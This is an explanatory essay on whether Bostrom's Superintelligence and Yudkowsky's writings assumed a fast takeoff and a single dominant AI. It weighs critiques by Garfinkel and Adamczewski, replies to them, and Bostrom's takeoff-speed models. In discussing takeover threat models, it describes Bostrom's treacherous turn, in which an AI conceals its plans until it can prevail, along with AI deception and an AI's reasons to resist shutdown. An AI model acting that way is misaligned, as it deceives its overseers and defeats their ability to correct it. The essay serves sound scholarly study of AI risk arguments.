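# Did Superintelligence and the texts around it assume a fast takeoff and a single unified agent?

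## What is the dispute, and what would it mean for a text to "assume" something?

In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, considers what could happen once machines surpass humans in general intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an essayist and researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been writing about the same prospect for years. Their work contains the most detailed version of the argument that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. In this argument, someone builds an AI about as capable as a person, and a far more capable one soon follows. That AI pursues some goal, and most goals its makers might think to give it would be harmful if pursued by something so capable. It also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't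 pursue its goal if they did.

Between 2018 and 2021, several researchers in or near effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, re-examined this argument. They concluded that it depends on a sudden jump in AI capability and on one AI becoming far more capable than all the others. Defenders answered that the same texts discuss slow transitions, many competing AIs and superintelligence made up of many minds. Both sides can support their claims with passages from the texts, so quoting them doesn't settle the dispute.

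The classic texts are these:

- 2008: Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", and his blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson over whether AI would "foom", i.e. shoot up in ability
- 2013: Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

The reappraisals, with two of the replies:

- 2018: a February blog post against a fast takeoff by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; a conference talk by Ben Garfinkel of the Future of Humanity Institute, Garfinkel's *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018)
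- 2019: Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*; Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March); Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), from May; and, on the other side, Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (August)
- 2020: Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020); a long July interview, Garfinkel and Lempel's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*; and *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*, which came with eighty minutes of video

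Some objections were older. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a public question session after the interview, Garfinkel credited Hanson and the researcher Katja Grace with good critiques that were already more than a decade old. He also thought that someone could have written Christiano's 2018 post in the mid-2000s.

### The vocabulary

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by duration: a fast one lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, a slow one decades to centuries. If an AI could do one engineer's job on Monday and outperform all the world's engineers together by Thursday, that would be a fast takeoff. (Later authors often say "slow" of a transition that lasts a few years. On Bostrom's scale that is moderate, and a good deal of confusion starts there.)

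A *discontinuity* is a jump in capability well above the earlier trend. For example, translation software might improve by one point a year on a test, then by thirty points with a single new system.

A *decisive strategic advantage*, a term from the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. A wiki entry on the EA Forum (2020), a discussion site for effective altruists, adds that whether a lead is large enough depends on the holder's situation. Its example is a squadron of modern bombers, which might have conquered the world in the year 1000 but could not today.

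A *singleton* is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), it can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart. The opposite is a *multipolar outcome*, in which several powers or AI systems share control after the takeoff. An example is a world where ten companies each run very capable AIs and none can dictate to the rest.

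*Collective superintelligence* is many smaller minds, organised so that together they vastly outperform any present cognitive system across many very general domains. The EA Forum's definition comes from Bostrom's book. An example would be a million AI programs, each about as good as a decent engineer, that together finish in a week what an industry now finishes in ten years.

The last term, the *treacherous turn*, describes an AI that behaves well while it is weak and acts on different goals once it is strong enough to prevail. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it does this by being helpful and making money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and it hides the idea until nobody can stop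 it. The AI's behaviour changes suddenly, but its ability need not. In Bostrom's story, the researchers raise the AI's intelligence gradually, and its behaviour becomes more reassuring until it strikes.

### Speed and continuity

People on both sides of the dispute confuse the idea that AI progress will be quick with the idea that it will jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tries to separate the two. Its author thinks the distinction is also relevant to the claim that the arguments for AI risk have changed over the years.

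Some invented numbers show the difference between a fast takeoff and a discontinuity. Suppose an AI's ability has doubled every day since measurement began. After ten days it is about a thousand times higher (2 to the tenth power is 1,024), but it has never departed from its trend. This is a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, with no discontinuity. Now suppose instead that ability rises by one point a year, except that a new method once adds five points overnight. That is a discontinuity, but if ability had a hundred points left to rise, the jump shortens the time needed only from 100 years to 95.

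In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the past rate it delivers at once. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) By that measure, jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in the history of technology.

Growth that keeps speeding up is hard to classify as continuous or discontinuous. If the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, then ten doublings take just under two years, and the last three take about five days. This curve has no jump in it, but someone who checks once a year and extends the trend from the first slow stretch will record an enormous one. Two people who agree about the whole curve can therefore disagree about whether to call the transition continuous, depending partly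 on how often they measure and which earlier trend they extend.

It also matters where on the capability scale a jump happens. Garfinkel calls a jump from AI of little consequence to human-level general AI "sudden emergence", and a further jump from there to radical superintelligence an "explosive aftermath". Writers often discuss the two together as if each implied the other, though either could happen alone. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* notes that when someone says "hard takeoff", it is often unclear which one they mean. Takeoff in Bostrom's sense starts at human level, so sudden emergence comes before it. Bostrom's pages on slow takeoff therefore don't rebut the criticism that the classic authors took sudden emergence for granted.

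### Three claims inside "a single unified agent"

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why the charge about speed and the charge about a single AI usually appear together. If the change is gradual, the outcome depends less on any one agent and more on ordinary political and economic competition. If it is sudden, there is little warning, and whoever is in front may stay there. That link is plausible, but "a single unified agent" combines three claims, and speed matters more to some of them than to others.

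One claim is that some project or system gets far ahead of all the others. This concerns the gap between the best AI and the next best. A summary posted under Adamczewski's piece points out that some of the newer arguments need only a gap between AIs and humans. If a thousand rival AIs all outclass people, humans may lose control of the future even if none of those AIs is far ahead of the others.

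Another claim is that a singleton forms, meaning that one decision-maker ends up at the top. A big lead could produce a singleton, but Bostrom lists other routes that don't require one. For example, advanced cultures might all converge on the same values, or a moral code that told people to favour its other followers might spread until staying outside it became too great a disadvantage. A lead also doesn't guarantee a singleton, since whoever holds a decisive strategic advantage could decline to use it.

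The remaining claim is that the AI itself is one system, acting as a single decision-maker in pursuit of one set of goals. This is independent of the other two claims. A government might gain an unbeatable lead from thousands of narrow AI tools that have no goals of their own. Or the world might fill up with AIs that are each a unified agent but hold one another in check for centuries, so that there is no singleton.

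Nine years before *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished being under a single ruler from being internally unified, writing that "a singleton need not be monolithic." It could contain a great variety of agents who pursue their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. The EA Forum entry on the term qualifies this a little, since it says humanity must behave roughly like a coherent agent to count as a singleton. The two statements are compatible if the world order acts coherently as a whole, when it settles matters such as war and taxes, while the agents within it differ. But the word "agency" in the definition makes it easy to confuse "one ruler" with "one mind", and a reader who does so will read the third claim into pages where Bostrom made only the second.

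### What counts as assuming

Critics have used "assume" in at least two senses. Garfinkel and Lempel discuss a scenario that classic presentations "seem to presume", meaning they leave it in the background without arguing for it. Adamczewski holds that the book "relies on the assumption" of a discontinuous jump, meaning its conclusion doesn't follow without one. A defender can answer the first complaint by citing the page where the author argues for the claim or sets out the alternatives. That doesn't answer the second, because an author can spend a chapter on slow takeoffs and still reach a conclusion that only a fast one supports.

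An author can take a claim as a premise without argument, argue for it, call it the likeliest case, or present it as one case among several. Only the first is an assumption in the everyday sense, but the author may still have to defend a claim made in one of the other ways. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that it was an open question whether a singleton would eventually form, and that he thought it more likely than not. He has to defend that probability, but showing that a singleton is not inevitable doesn't refute it.

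Each position that critics attack gets one of three verdicts. It is *held* if the author asserts it in the text or the text's conclusion depends on it. It is *absorbed* if it is not held but readers demonstrably took it from the text. It is *never held* if neither applies.

A town council's leaflet to houses by a river could treat the claim that the water rises overnight in several ways. It could use the claim as an unargued premise, as in "since the river comes up overnight, move your papers upstairs before bed". It could support the claim with gauge readings from past floods, say that an overnight rise is what households should most expect, or merely list it beside a rise over three days. If the leaflet only lists an overnight rise but then concludes that nobody will have time to drive out, it still holds the claim, because its conclusion requires it. If it concludes instead that households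 should buy insurance, it needs no view about speed. Suppose this insurance leaflet has a drowned house at dawn on its cover, and residents later tell visitors that, according to the council, floods come overnight. The residents have then absorbed a position that the leaflet does not hold. And if a critic complains that the council assumes the dam will burst, when there is no dam in the leaflet and no reader came away with that idea, then nobody held the position.

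As the insurance case suggests, the verdict can depend on how strong a conclusion one attributes to the author. A commenter under Adamczewski's piece had the impression that many people persuaded by the jump-based arguments think a jump is less than 50% likely, perhaps very unlikely, but still worth preparing for. One needs a probable route to catastrophe to conclude that catastrophe is probable, but much less to conclude that somebody ought to work on the problem. Some claims in the literature require even less. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) write that handing control to machines is risky because machines may not share human values, and then name two factors that could make the handover sudden and so increase the risk. In their account, speed worsens a danger that exists without it. Critics can miss this when they rebuild an argument as a list of premises.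 *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, from a five-part series that does this for Bostrom's book, consists of arguments against a fast takeoff. Those arguments undermine the conclusion only if it depends on a fast takeoff.

"Absorbed" is hard to establish because readers must "demonstrably" have taken the assumption from the text. Emphasis is a reason to look for this, but it isn't enough to show it. Garfinkel says that the book contains many other perspectives on the future of AI but gives more than a hundred pages to one fairly specific vision of the risk, and readers tend to remember what a book covers at length. Better evidence is a reader who states the position and names the text as its source, or a summary from the time, such as *Superintelligence 5*, part of a weekly online reading group that worked through the book section by section. Later recollections are weaker evidence. In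 the 2020 question session, Garfinkel recalled a strong feeling among effective altruists a few years earlier that human-level AI would probably arrive as a sudden event, though he allowed that he might be exaggerating. One person who had moved in the same circles replied that the description mostly didn't match their experience, but the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's account than to that reply.

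## What did the reappraisals say the texts assumed?

Adamczewski and Garfinkel both say that the classic texts assume a sudden jump in AI capability, but they mean different jumps and different things by "assume".

Adamczewski's criticism is mainly about *Superintelligence*, which he writes "relies on the assumption" that superintelligent AI will probably arrive through a discontinuous jump in an AI system's capabilities rather than through gradual progress. On his reading, Bostrom locates the danger in the *alignment problem*, the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and combines this with the jump to conclude that an existential catastrophe is a likely outcome. Other writers have since dropped the assumption of a jump but still worry about alignment. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace think that AIs with the wrong goals could spread through the economy until human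 values have little influence. Adamczewski thought they hadn't taken a view on whether that would be an existential risk.

He names three steps in the book's argument for which the jump is crucial:

- *A single AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage.* To dominate the world, an AI has to be far ahead of every other AI as well as of people. If a dozen companies improve their systems steadily and copy one another, the best is usually only a little better than the second best. A jump could put one of them out of reach.
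- *People can't solve the alignment problem by trial and error.* Engineers usually learn from failures that are bad enough to notice and mild enough to survive. If an AI goes from harmless to unstoppable in one jump, there may be no failures of that kind.
- *There is likely to be a treacherous turn.* Without a jump, weaker AIs would presumably try to deceive people and do it badly, and people would catch them. A summary posted under Adamczewski's piece gives this reason.

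AI Impacts agrees with the first step, saying that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity. A commenter under Adamczewski's piece questioned the second step, imagining decades of worsening accidents that people see but fail to prevent.

Since this charge is about what the book's conclusion needs, a defender would have to show that catastrophe remains likely when progress is gradual, or that Bostrom concluded something weaker. Whether Bostrom argued for the jump makes no difference. ("Assumption" is a slightly unfortunate word for this, since it suggests that Bostrom offered no argument.)

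Another commenter objected that dividing the arguments into old and new doesn't separate those that assume a sudden jump from those that don't. Early writers on LessWrong worried about whether an AI would keep its values while rewriting itself, which has nothing to do with rapid growth. The more recent worry about arms races depends on people expecting a sudden gain to reward whoever moves first. This is a fair objection to the claim that everyone used to believe in jumps and then stopped. It is weaker against the claim about *Superintelligence*, which could rely on a jump even if other early writers didn't.

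Adamczewski's wording is also ambiguous. Superintelligent AI could "emerge through" a jump if human-level AI appears suddenly, or if human-level AI arrives gradually and then improves rapidly.

### The brain in a box

Garfinkel is more specific about the jump, and less specific about the texts. In the 2020 interview, Garfinkel and Lempel discuss a line of argument found in Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky's essays and papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Garfinkel has three objections to it, and the first is that many classic presentations seem to presume one particular course of AI development. (The others concern how AI systems come by their goals and what follows from having them.)

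He calls this the brain-in-a-box scenario, borrowing the phrase from Yudkowsky. For a while, AI improves without changing the world very much. There are systems such as self-driving cars and programs that diagnose diseases from images, but each does one narrow thing. Then, over a day or perhaps a month, a single system appears that is about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. It is "almost like a human brain sitting on a computer somewhere".

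Garfinkel describes this scenario as "almost implicitly background" to many presentations. The explicit arguments start once the human-like AI exists, and are about how it would become radically superintelligent. When Lempel asked whether he was objecting to the uneventful world beforehand or the explosion afterwards, Garfinkel said that he mainly meant the first, and that people had discussed the second "pretty extensively". So his main criticism is about the sudden emergence of human-like AI, and he grants that the classic authors argued for the explosion that follows.

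The scenario combines several claims, and some could be false while others are true. AI might transform the economy for decades and then reach general ability suddenly. Human-level AI might come abruptly, but in fifty laboratories at once. Or the first system able to do everything a person can do might already be much better than people at most of it.

That last possibility is part of what Garfinkel calls smooth expansion. Each year, AI systems as a group can do a few more of the things that people do. Individual systems also become more general, act over longer periods and need less supervision. Eventually one system can do the last remaining task, but by then it has long outperformed people at most of the others, and the world is already full of very capable AIs. In another alternative, which Garfinkel takes from Drexler, specialised systems continue to do most of the work. Garfinkel's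 own best guess was messier than either, with many kinds of systems improving gradually in a way that's hard to describe.

In the question session after the interview, Garfinkel added that if progress is smooth, the line between having human-level general AI and not having it is blurry or arbitrary. This creates a difficulty for Bostrom's definition of takeoff, which starts at human level. The definition assumes that the arrival of human-level AI can be dated at least roughly, but not that it is sudden. Bostrom's choice of starting point is therefore not enough to show that he presumed a brain in a box.

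### Why Garfinkel separates the two jumps

The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes it as a discontinuity "to (rather than from) AGI". Either jump could happen with or without the other:

- *Both:* AI does little of importance until a human-level system appears one month, and it is radically superintelligent by the next.
- *Sudden emergence only:* the human-level system appears just as abruptly, but then each improvement is harder than the last, and after twenty years it is still only somewhat better than a person.
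- *Explosive aftermath only:* AI takes over one kind of work after another for thirty years. Then it takes over the last parts of AI research that still needed people, and capabilities shoot up.
- *Neither:* AI takes over work gradually and continues to improve gradually after it has overtaken people.

In his draft on discontinuities, Garfinkel treats the two jumps as separate hypotheses with different premises and implications. The difference matters because if human-level AI comes gradually, people have more time to deal with the risks beforehand, and a possible explosion at the end is a less urgent reason to worry now.

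The two assumptions do depend on each other in one place. Lempel suggested in the interview that the explosion might start when a single AI system can contribute more to AI progress than all the others put together. Garfinkel replied that in such a world an interesting jump must already have happened, or one system wouldn't be so far ahead.

The standard argument for an intelligence explosion starts with a human-like AI on a hard drive. Its makers can run it on more computers or let it change its own code, and as it gets smarter it gets better at making itself smarter. If it is the only capable AI in the world, it keeps all of these gains. But if a thousand systems nearly as good are already working on AI research, it adds only a little to their work, and any explosion is likely to involve many of them. An explosion can therefore happen without sudden emergence, but one confined to a single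 system seems to need something like sudden emergence, or some other way for that system to have got so far ahead. A text that predicts an explosion in a single system may therefore need an argument for sudden emergence, even if it never mentions the subject.

Garfinkel gave at least a one-in-three chance that technological and economic change will eventually become radically faster than it is now, just as it is now radically faster than it was a few hundred years ago. He put the chance of that transition taking around two years or less, if it happens, at below 5%. For a really large jump like the ones in the classic arguments, he said below 10%, and called the number "somewhat made up". None of these figures should carry much weight, but together they make his position clear enough. He thinks the world could speed up a great deal, and that people could adapt if the acceleration were smooth.

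Garfinkel isn't mainly objecting to the idea of a single AI either, although the "brain in a box" scenario has only one. When asked in the question session whether several badly aligned AIs competing for power would also be an existential risk, he said they would. He wouldn't count on them to keep one another in check, just as endangered gorillas shouldn't count on warring communities to balance each other out. He did think smoother progress makes it harder to explain how one group could get far ahead, but he wasn't sure how uneven progress would have to be for that to become plausible.

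Garfinkel thinks the main benefit of smooth progress is that people get warnings and can practise on less dangerous systems. His example is a simulated robot gripper that seemed to be handling an object but had placed itself between the object and the camera. He calls this a low-level form of deception, and expects people to notice many such cases if AI develops gradually. He and Adamczewski therefore agree that a jump would reduce the chance to learn from mistakes. They disagree about which jump the texts' arguments depend on and whether the authors argued for it.

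### How little argument is "presuming"?

Garfinkel's own account shows that "presume" fits some of the classic texts better than others. He thought that very little writing argued for anything like a brain in a box, apart from some of the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson and a few paragraphs in various white papers. He couldn't recall anything in *Superintelligence* that directly weighed the brain in a box against smooth expansion, or that argued for expecting a brain in a box.

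Garfinkel had picked up the reasons for sudden emergence largely from conversation. One is an analogy with evolution. Humans can go to the moon and chimpanzees can't, yet not many generations separate humans from ancestors who could make only crude tools, so perhaps AI will also achieve little for a long time and then suddenly a great deal. Garfinkel knew of at most a page of writing that developed this analogy into an argument for a jump. A second reason is that a single insight might turn weak AI into general AI, which he says Yudkowsky argued in the debate with Hanson. A third is that computing power drives progress, so human-level AI will follow when computers pass some threshold.

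The charge is therefore different for each writer. By Garfinkel's account, Yudkowsky argued for at least one route to sudden emergence, so the complaint against him is that the argument was short or unconvincing. The complaint against Bostrom is that he didn't discuss the matter. Only Bostrom would be assuming sudden emergence in the ordinary sense, and only if his argument needs it.

Garfinkel reports little criticism of the draft, which few people had read. One person told him he was being unfair to arguments just because nobody had written them up. That would be a good reason for him to take sudden emergence more seriously, but the critic was still conceding his point that the arguments weren't in the texts. Someone in the question session wanted to write the missing defence of sudden emergence, but later told another participant that they hadn't written it.

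### Elverlin's reply

Søren Elverlin replied to Garfinkel in two sessions of the AISafety.com Reading Group. He said that a number of the arguments Garfinkel criticised don't appear in *Superintelligence* or in the Yudkowsky–Hanson debate. He didn't list these arguments in the note he posted with the recordings, but he warned there that his summary was incomplete.

If he is right, how much it matters depends on what Garfinkel claimed. On sudden emergence, Garfinkel's complaint is that Bostrom says too little, so someone who searches the book for an argument that human-level AI will appear abruptly, and finds none, has confirmed part of the complaint. The same result would have proved Garfinkel wrong if he had said that Bostrom makes such an argument. Searching the book for the claim won't settle whether Bostrom's argument needs it.

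It is easy to accuse an author of assuming something he never wrote, so a critic should identify a step in the text that fails if AI has already changed the world before it reaches human level. Garfinkel describes in general terms what a smoother path would change, but in the interview he doesn't cite a passage where Bostrom goes wrong. Adamczewski does name such steps.

Elverlin also complained that people can't qualify every claim carefully when speaking, and that an interview has no references to the passages under discussion. Lempel accepted that interviews have these drawbacks and pointed him to written versions, including the draft on discontinuities. Elverlin had seen them but set them aside early on, and now said he would read them carefully. In his recordings, he was therefore replying more to what Garfinkel said aloud than to Garfinkel's fullest statement of this charge. The interview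 wasn't entirely spontaneous, though. According to a reply from 80,000 Hours in Garfinkel's question session, about nine months passed between the first recording and the release, mainly because Garfinkel and Lempel wanted to redo several parts they thought they had got wrong.

Elverlin thought Lempel should have pressed harder in one exchange. Lempel had asked what would happen if narrow AIs became very good at programming AI, since that might lead quickly to human-level AI and then to a takeoff. Garfinkel answered that science consists of many tasks. Making computer chips, for example, involves designing them, planning and building factories, finding materials and much else, so AI would take over the work in pieces and there would be no particular year in which science became automatic. Elverlin pointed out that Lempel had asked about programming AI, but Garfinkel had answered about science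 in general. Lempel agreed that a follow-up would have been useful.

This seems right. Writing AI software takes fewer kinds of work than running a chip factory, so AI might take it over sooner and more abruptly. Defenders of sudden emergence can use this argument about what will happen, but it doesn't show that Bostrom or Yudkowsky had made it.

### Were the arguments taken too literally?

Sammy Martin offered a more conciliatory reply, first in a LessWrong essay and then in the question session. He thought the old arguments were correct at a high level of abstraction and that people had applied them too literally. A sufficiently capable AI would make progress very fast, but that doesn't imply that fast progress must start suddenly or in one particular AI.

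In the essay, Martin asks what would happen if someone dropped an already superhuman AI into a world with no other AI in it. His answer is that it would improve itself rapidly, and he says people who expect gradual progress can agree. They dispute whether the world will look like that when such an AI arrives. On this view, the intelligence explosion argument gives a sufficient condition for very fast growth but leaves open what happens on the way there. To show that there will be a jump, the argument needs a further premise, e.g. that AI can't improve itself at all below some threshold and can do so very well just above it.

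Martin extended this to two other well-known claims. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that an AI could combine almost any goal with high intelligence. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that many different goals would give an AI reasons to do the same things, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. He told Garfinkel that both are essential to any argument about AI risk, though such an argument also needs other premises. He thought the mistake was treating a vague first picture as the whole argument, rather than believing something false.

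Garfinkel doesn't consider either of the two theses incorrect as traditionally formulated. He objects that they are "not nearly sufficient" for a high level of risk, although many presentations treated them as nearly sufficient.

He didn't accept it for growth. In the 2008 debate, he pointed out, Yudkowsky and Hanson *both* started from the view that growth would become much faster. They disagreed about how sudden, extreme and localised the increase would be. If growth is in fact unlikely to rise in that way, then a classic argument has a mistaken premise, and describing it as abstract won't rescue it. (He added that even the shared premise, that growth will eventually become much faster, is an open question in economics.)

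Garfinkel's argument is stronger on the debate with Hanson, because readers can't be faulted for taking an argument too literally if its author meant it literally. Martin's account could still be right about other texts, but that depends on who added the idea of a sudden takeoff by a single system, which he doesn't settle. Martin has described an error in the book if Bostrom added it, and a misreading of the book if readers did.

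Martin also asked whether the old arguments have a correct "intuitive core". Garfinkel said he thinks they do. The core he described is roughly that AI systems that have more power than people, and different goals, would be dangerous because nobody could stop them from acting on those goals. Their makers might also struggle to rule out small differences in goals that turn out to matter a great deal. He finds the same core in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which doesn't necessarily involve a jump. He wasn't sure anyone could turn the core into a rigorous argument.

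He said explicitly that discontinuity is not part of this core, but in the same sentence he called an expectation of discontinuous "(or at least very fast)" progress a key part of the classic arguments. The phrase in brackets makes the charge much weaker, because it would fit even a text that predicted a takeoff lasting days along a smooth curve, with no sudden emergence of human-level AI beforehand. In the interview he had carefully separated the run-up to human-level AI from what follows it, so a reader who knows only this remark could easily think he was making a different accusation from the one he made there.

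### Had readers already noticed?

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, objected to one of Garfinkel's slides because he thought it implied that nobody had noticed problems with the classic arguments until recently. Dai had noticed several himself, and linked to four of his posts and comments about them. Garfinkel replied that he hadn't meant to imply this, and that he thought he had mentioned Dai in the interview as someone with a different view of AI risk.

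Dai was worried about AI, but not entirely for the reasons in the classic arguments, which he thought had problems. If anything, he strengthens the case against the texts, since he noticed these problems while agreeing that AI is dangerous. But his objection does count against any suggestion that the whole community had simply accepted what it read.

Several distinct charges come out of all this, and they need different kinds of answer:

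| Charge | Who makes it | What "assume" means here | What a defender would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence will probably arrive through a discontinuous jump | Adamczewski, about *Superintelligence* | The book's conclusion depends on it | Catastrophe is likely without a jump, or Bostrom's conclusion is weaker |
| One AI system gets far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage | Adamczewski, about *Superintelligence* | It is a step in the argument that needs the jump | One system could pull ahead under gradual progress, or the argument doesn't need it to |
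| Human-level AI appears abruptly in a world that AI has barely changed | Garfinkel and Lempel, about many classic presentations | Authors leave it in the background with little or no argument | The author argues for it, discusses a smoother path, or doesn't need it |
| Growth will rise in a sudden, extreme and localised way | Garfinkel, about the Yudkowsky–Hanson debate | Yudkowsky argues for it, perhaps wrongly | Yudkowsky's claim was weaker than this |
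| Very general AI systems matter more than collections of specialised ones | Drexler, as Garfinkel understands him | People tend to overestimate it | The texts give specialised systems a serious role |

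## Did Superintelligence assume a fast takeoff?

Chapter 4 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014, first edition, pp. 62–77) is about how long a takeoff would last. Bostrom concludes that it would probably take between minutes and years, though it could take decades or longer. He argues for this, so he didn't assume it in the everyday sense. It is harder to say how good his arguments are and whether they depend on human-level AI appearing suddenly.

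The clock starts when a machine roughly matches a representative adult who has the tools available in a developed country in 2014. It stops at what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence, which vastly exceeds the abilities of all the people of 2014 put together. On pages 63 to 65 he describes what people could do in the meantime:

- *Slow (decades or centuries):* People can test one approach after another, train experts and negotiate treaties. Most of what they prepared beforehand will turn out to be obsolete, because better solutions appear along the way.
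- *Moderate (months or years):* People can use the political and security systems they already have, but there isn't time to build new ones. In one example, digital workers pour into the labour market over several years and laid-off people protest until governments raise benefits or guarantee an income.
- *Fast (minutes, hours or days):* Almost everything depends on preparations already in place. People may lose before they notice anything unusual.

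Bostrom promises reasons to think a slow takeoff improbable, and says that a takeoff "will likely be explosive". He admits on page 65 that readers may find the slow case the most probable and the fast one absurd, because nothing so large has ever happened so quickly. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. By page 77 he says more cautiously that a fast or moderate takeoff "looks more likely", but that he can't exclude a slow one. He gives no numbers for either statement. In an endnote he adds that there might be no takeoff at all, though he thinks that would probably take something like an existential catastrophe.

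Bostrom also doesn't say in the chapter whether a fast takeoff is more likely than a moderate one. His verdict on page 77 is consistent with putting 5% on fast, 65% on moderate and 30% on slow, and also with putting 65% on fast and 5% on moderate. It is fair to say that he expected a takeoff to take years at most, but he didn't write that he expected it to take days.

### The equation

Bostrom splits the question of speed into two parts, how much effort goes into improving a system and how hard the system is to improve:

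> Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is design effort, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. If a team adds ten points to a system's score one year and, with the same effort, only five the next, recalcitrance has doubled. It often rises because people make the easy improvements first, but it can also fall. In a jigsaw puzzle, the edges are easy and the middle is hard, but the last pieces are easy again because there are few places left for them.

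The effort can come from the project's own staff, from the rest of the world or from the AI itself. At first the AI contributes little. Bostrom calls the point where it starts to contribute more than everyone else combined the *crossover*. Beyond that point, each improvement to the AI also adds to the effort going into the next one. (There may be no definite moment when this happens. An endnote allows that the AI might gradually overtake its engineers on one task after another.)

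The equation doesn't imply any particular speed. As an illustration, suppose that an AI's intelligence I starts at 1 and that the AI does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power equals I. The time it takes to reach 1,000 then depends entirely on recalcitrance:

| Recalcitrance | Equation | Intelligence after t years | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 year | dI/dt = I | e^t | About 6.9 years |
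| Rises in proportion to I | dI/dt = 1 | 1 + t | 999 years |
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = I² | 1/(1 − t) | Just under 1 year |

When recalcitrance rises with I, the AI gets better at research exactly as fast as the research gets harder, so it keeps gaining one point a year. When recalcitrance falls, the first doubling takes six months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Even constant recalcitrance can produce any of the three durations. The AI reaches 1,000 in about seven hours if recalcitrance is one hour instead of one year, and in about 69 years if it is ten years. The equation is therefore compatible with any speed of takeoff, and the prediction depends on the estimate of recalcitrance.

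Bostrom works through two models on pages 75 to 77. In the first, recalcitrance is constant and the system grows exponentially, as in the first row of the table. In the second, people apply a constant effort c from outside, and the system's capacity I initially doubles every 18 months, which requires recalcitrance to fall as 1/I. At the crossover, the AI's own effort has also reached c, doubling the total effort, and growth then follows dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system has grown a thousandfold just under 18 months after the crossover.

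By Bostrom's definitions, 18 months is a moderate takeoff. That figure also leaves out the time between human level and the crossover. Bostrom doesn't say where the crossover is. If it comes when the system is 16 times as capable as it was at human level, reaching it adds four doublings, or six years. If it comes at about a thousand times, reaching it adds fifteen years, and the whole takeoff starts to look slow. Growth in this model is also smooth, with no jump of the kind that Adamczewski says the book relies on.

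Bostrom offers both models only as illustrations. He claims they show that feedback after the crossover makes a takeoff faster than it would otherwise have been. That is hard to dispute, but it would also be true of a takeoff shortened from two centuries to one.

### Why Bostrom expects low recalcitrance

He thinks recalcitrance would be fairly high for paths to superintelligence that don't use machines. Better diets have already produced most of the gains they can. Genetic selection has to wait for children to grow up. Organisations run by people work at human speed, and he doesn't see how improving them could lead to more than a slow takeoff. His conclusion about speed therefore applies to AI and to *whole brain emulation*, which means scanning a brain in detail and running it as software.

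Creating the first brain emulation is harder than improving it, because the first may need a great deal of scanning equipment, while improvements mostly require changing software. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to drop sharply after the first success and perhaps rise again once people have made the obvious improvements.

For AI he describes several ways in which recalcitrance could be low:

- *One key insight (page 69):* Suppose that an AI needs twelve components, and researchers spend thirty years improving eleven of them while nobody can work out the twelfth. When someone finally does, the AI gets the benefit of all thirty years at once. It might go from below human level to far above it without stopping in between.
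- *Two subsystems (pages 69 and 70):* An AI might use whichever is better of a specialised subsystem that scores 50 and a general one that scores 10 and gains 10 a year. Its performance stays at 50 for four years and then starts rising by 10 a year, though nobody is working any harder.
- *A narrow human range (page 70):* People think of a dull person and Einstein as far apart, but on a scale that includes mice and every possible machine they may be close together. An AI could improve steadily, look stupid for years, and then pass through the whole human range in a month. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky for this.
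- *Content overhang (pages 71 and 73):* An AI might read as well as a ten-year-old but at the speed of TextRunner, a research program of the time that extracted facts from 500 million web pages. It might then be about as capable as an adult overall, because it knows so little. A few weeks later it has read the Library of Congress.
- *Hardware overhang (pages 72 and 73):* By the time the software reaches human level, there may already be enough computing power to run many copies of it very quickly. If the first version runs on an ordinary PC, a million dollars could buy thousands of times as much hardware.

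These are mostly claims about what could happen. Bostrom says it is difficult to predict how hard it would be to improve the algorithms of the first human-level AI. He is more confident about hardware, but he concedes on page 77 that the first such AI might come from a large project already running on expensive supercomputers, at a time when computers have stopped getting cheaper. That project would have no hardware overhang to use up.

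The strongest wording in the chapter is in the caption to a diagram on page 70, where Bostrom writes that getting a machine to the level of a "village idiot" will "almost certainly" take longer than getting it from there to well beyond any human. But this compares two periods without giving the length of either. If the first lasts eighty years, the second could last forty, which would be a slow takeoff.

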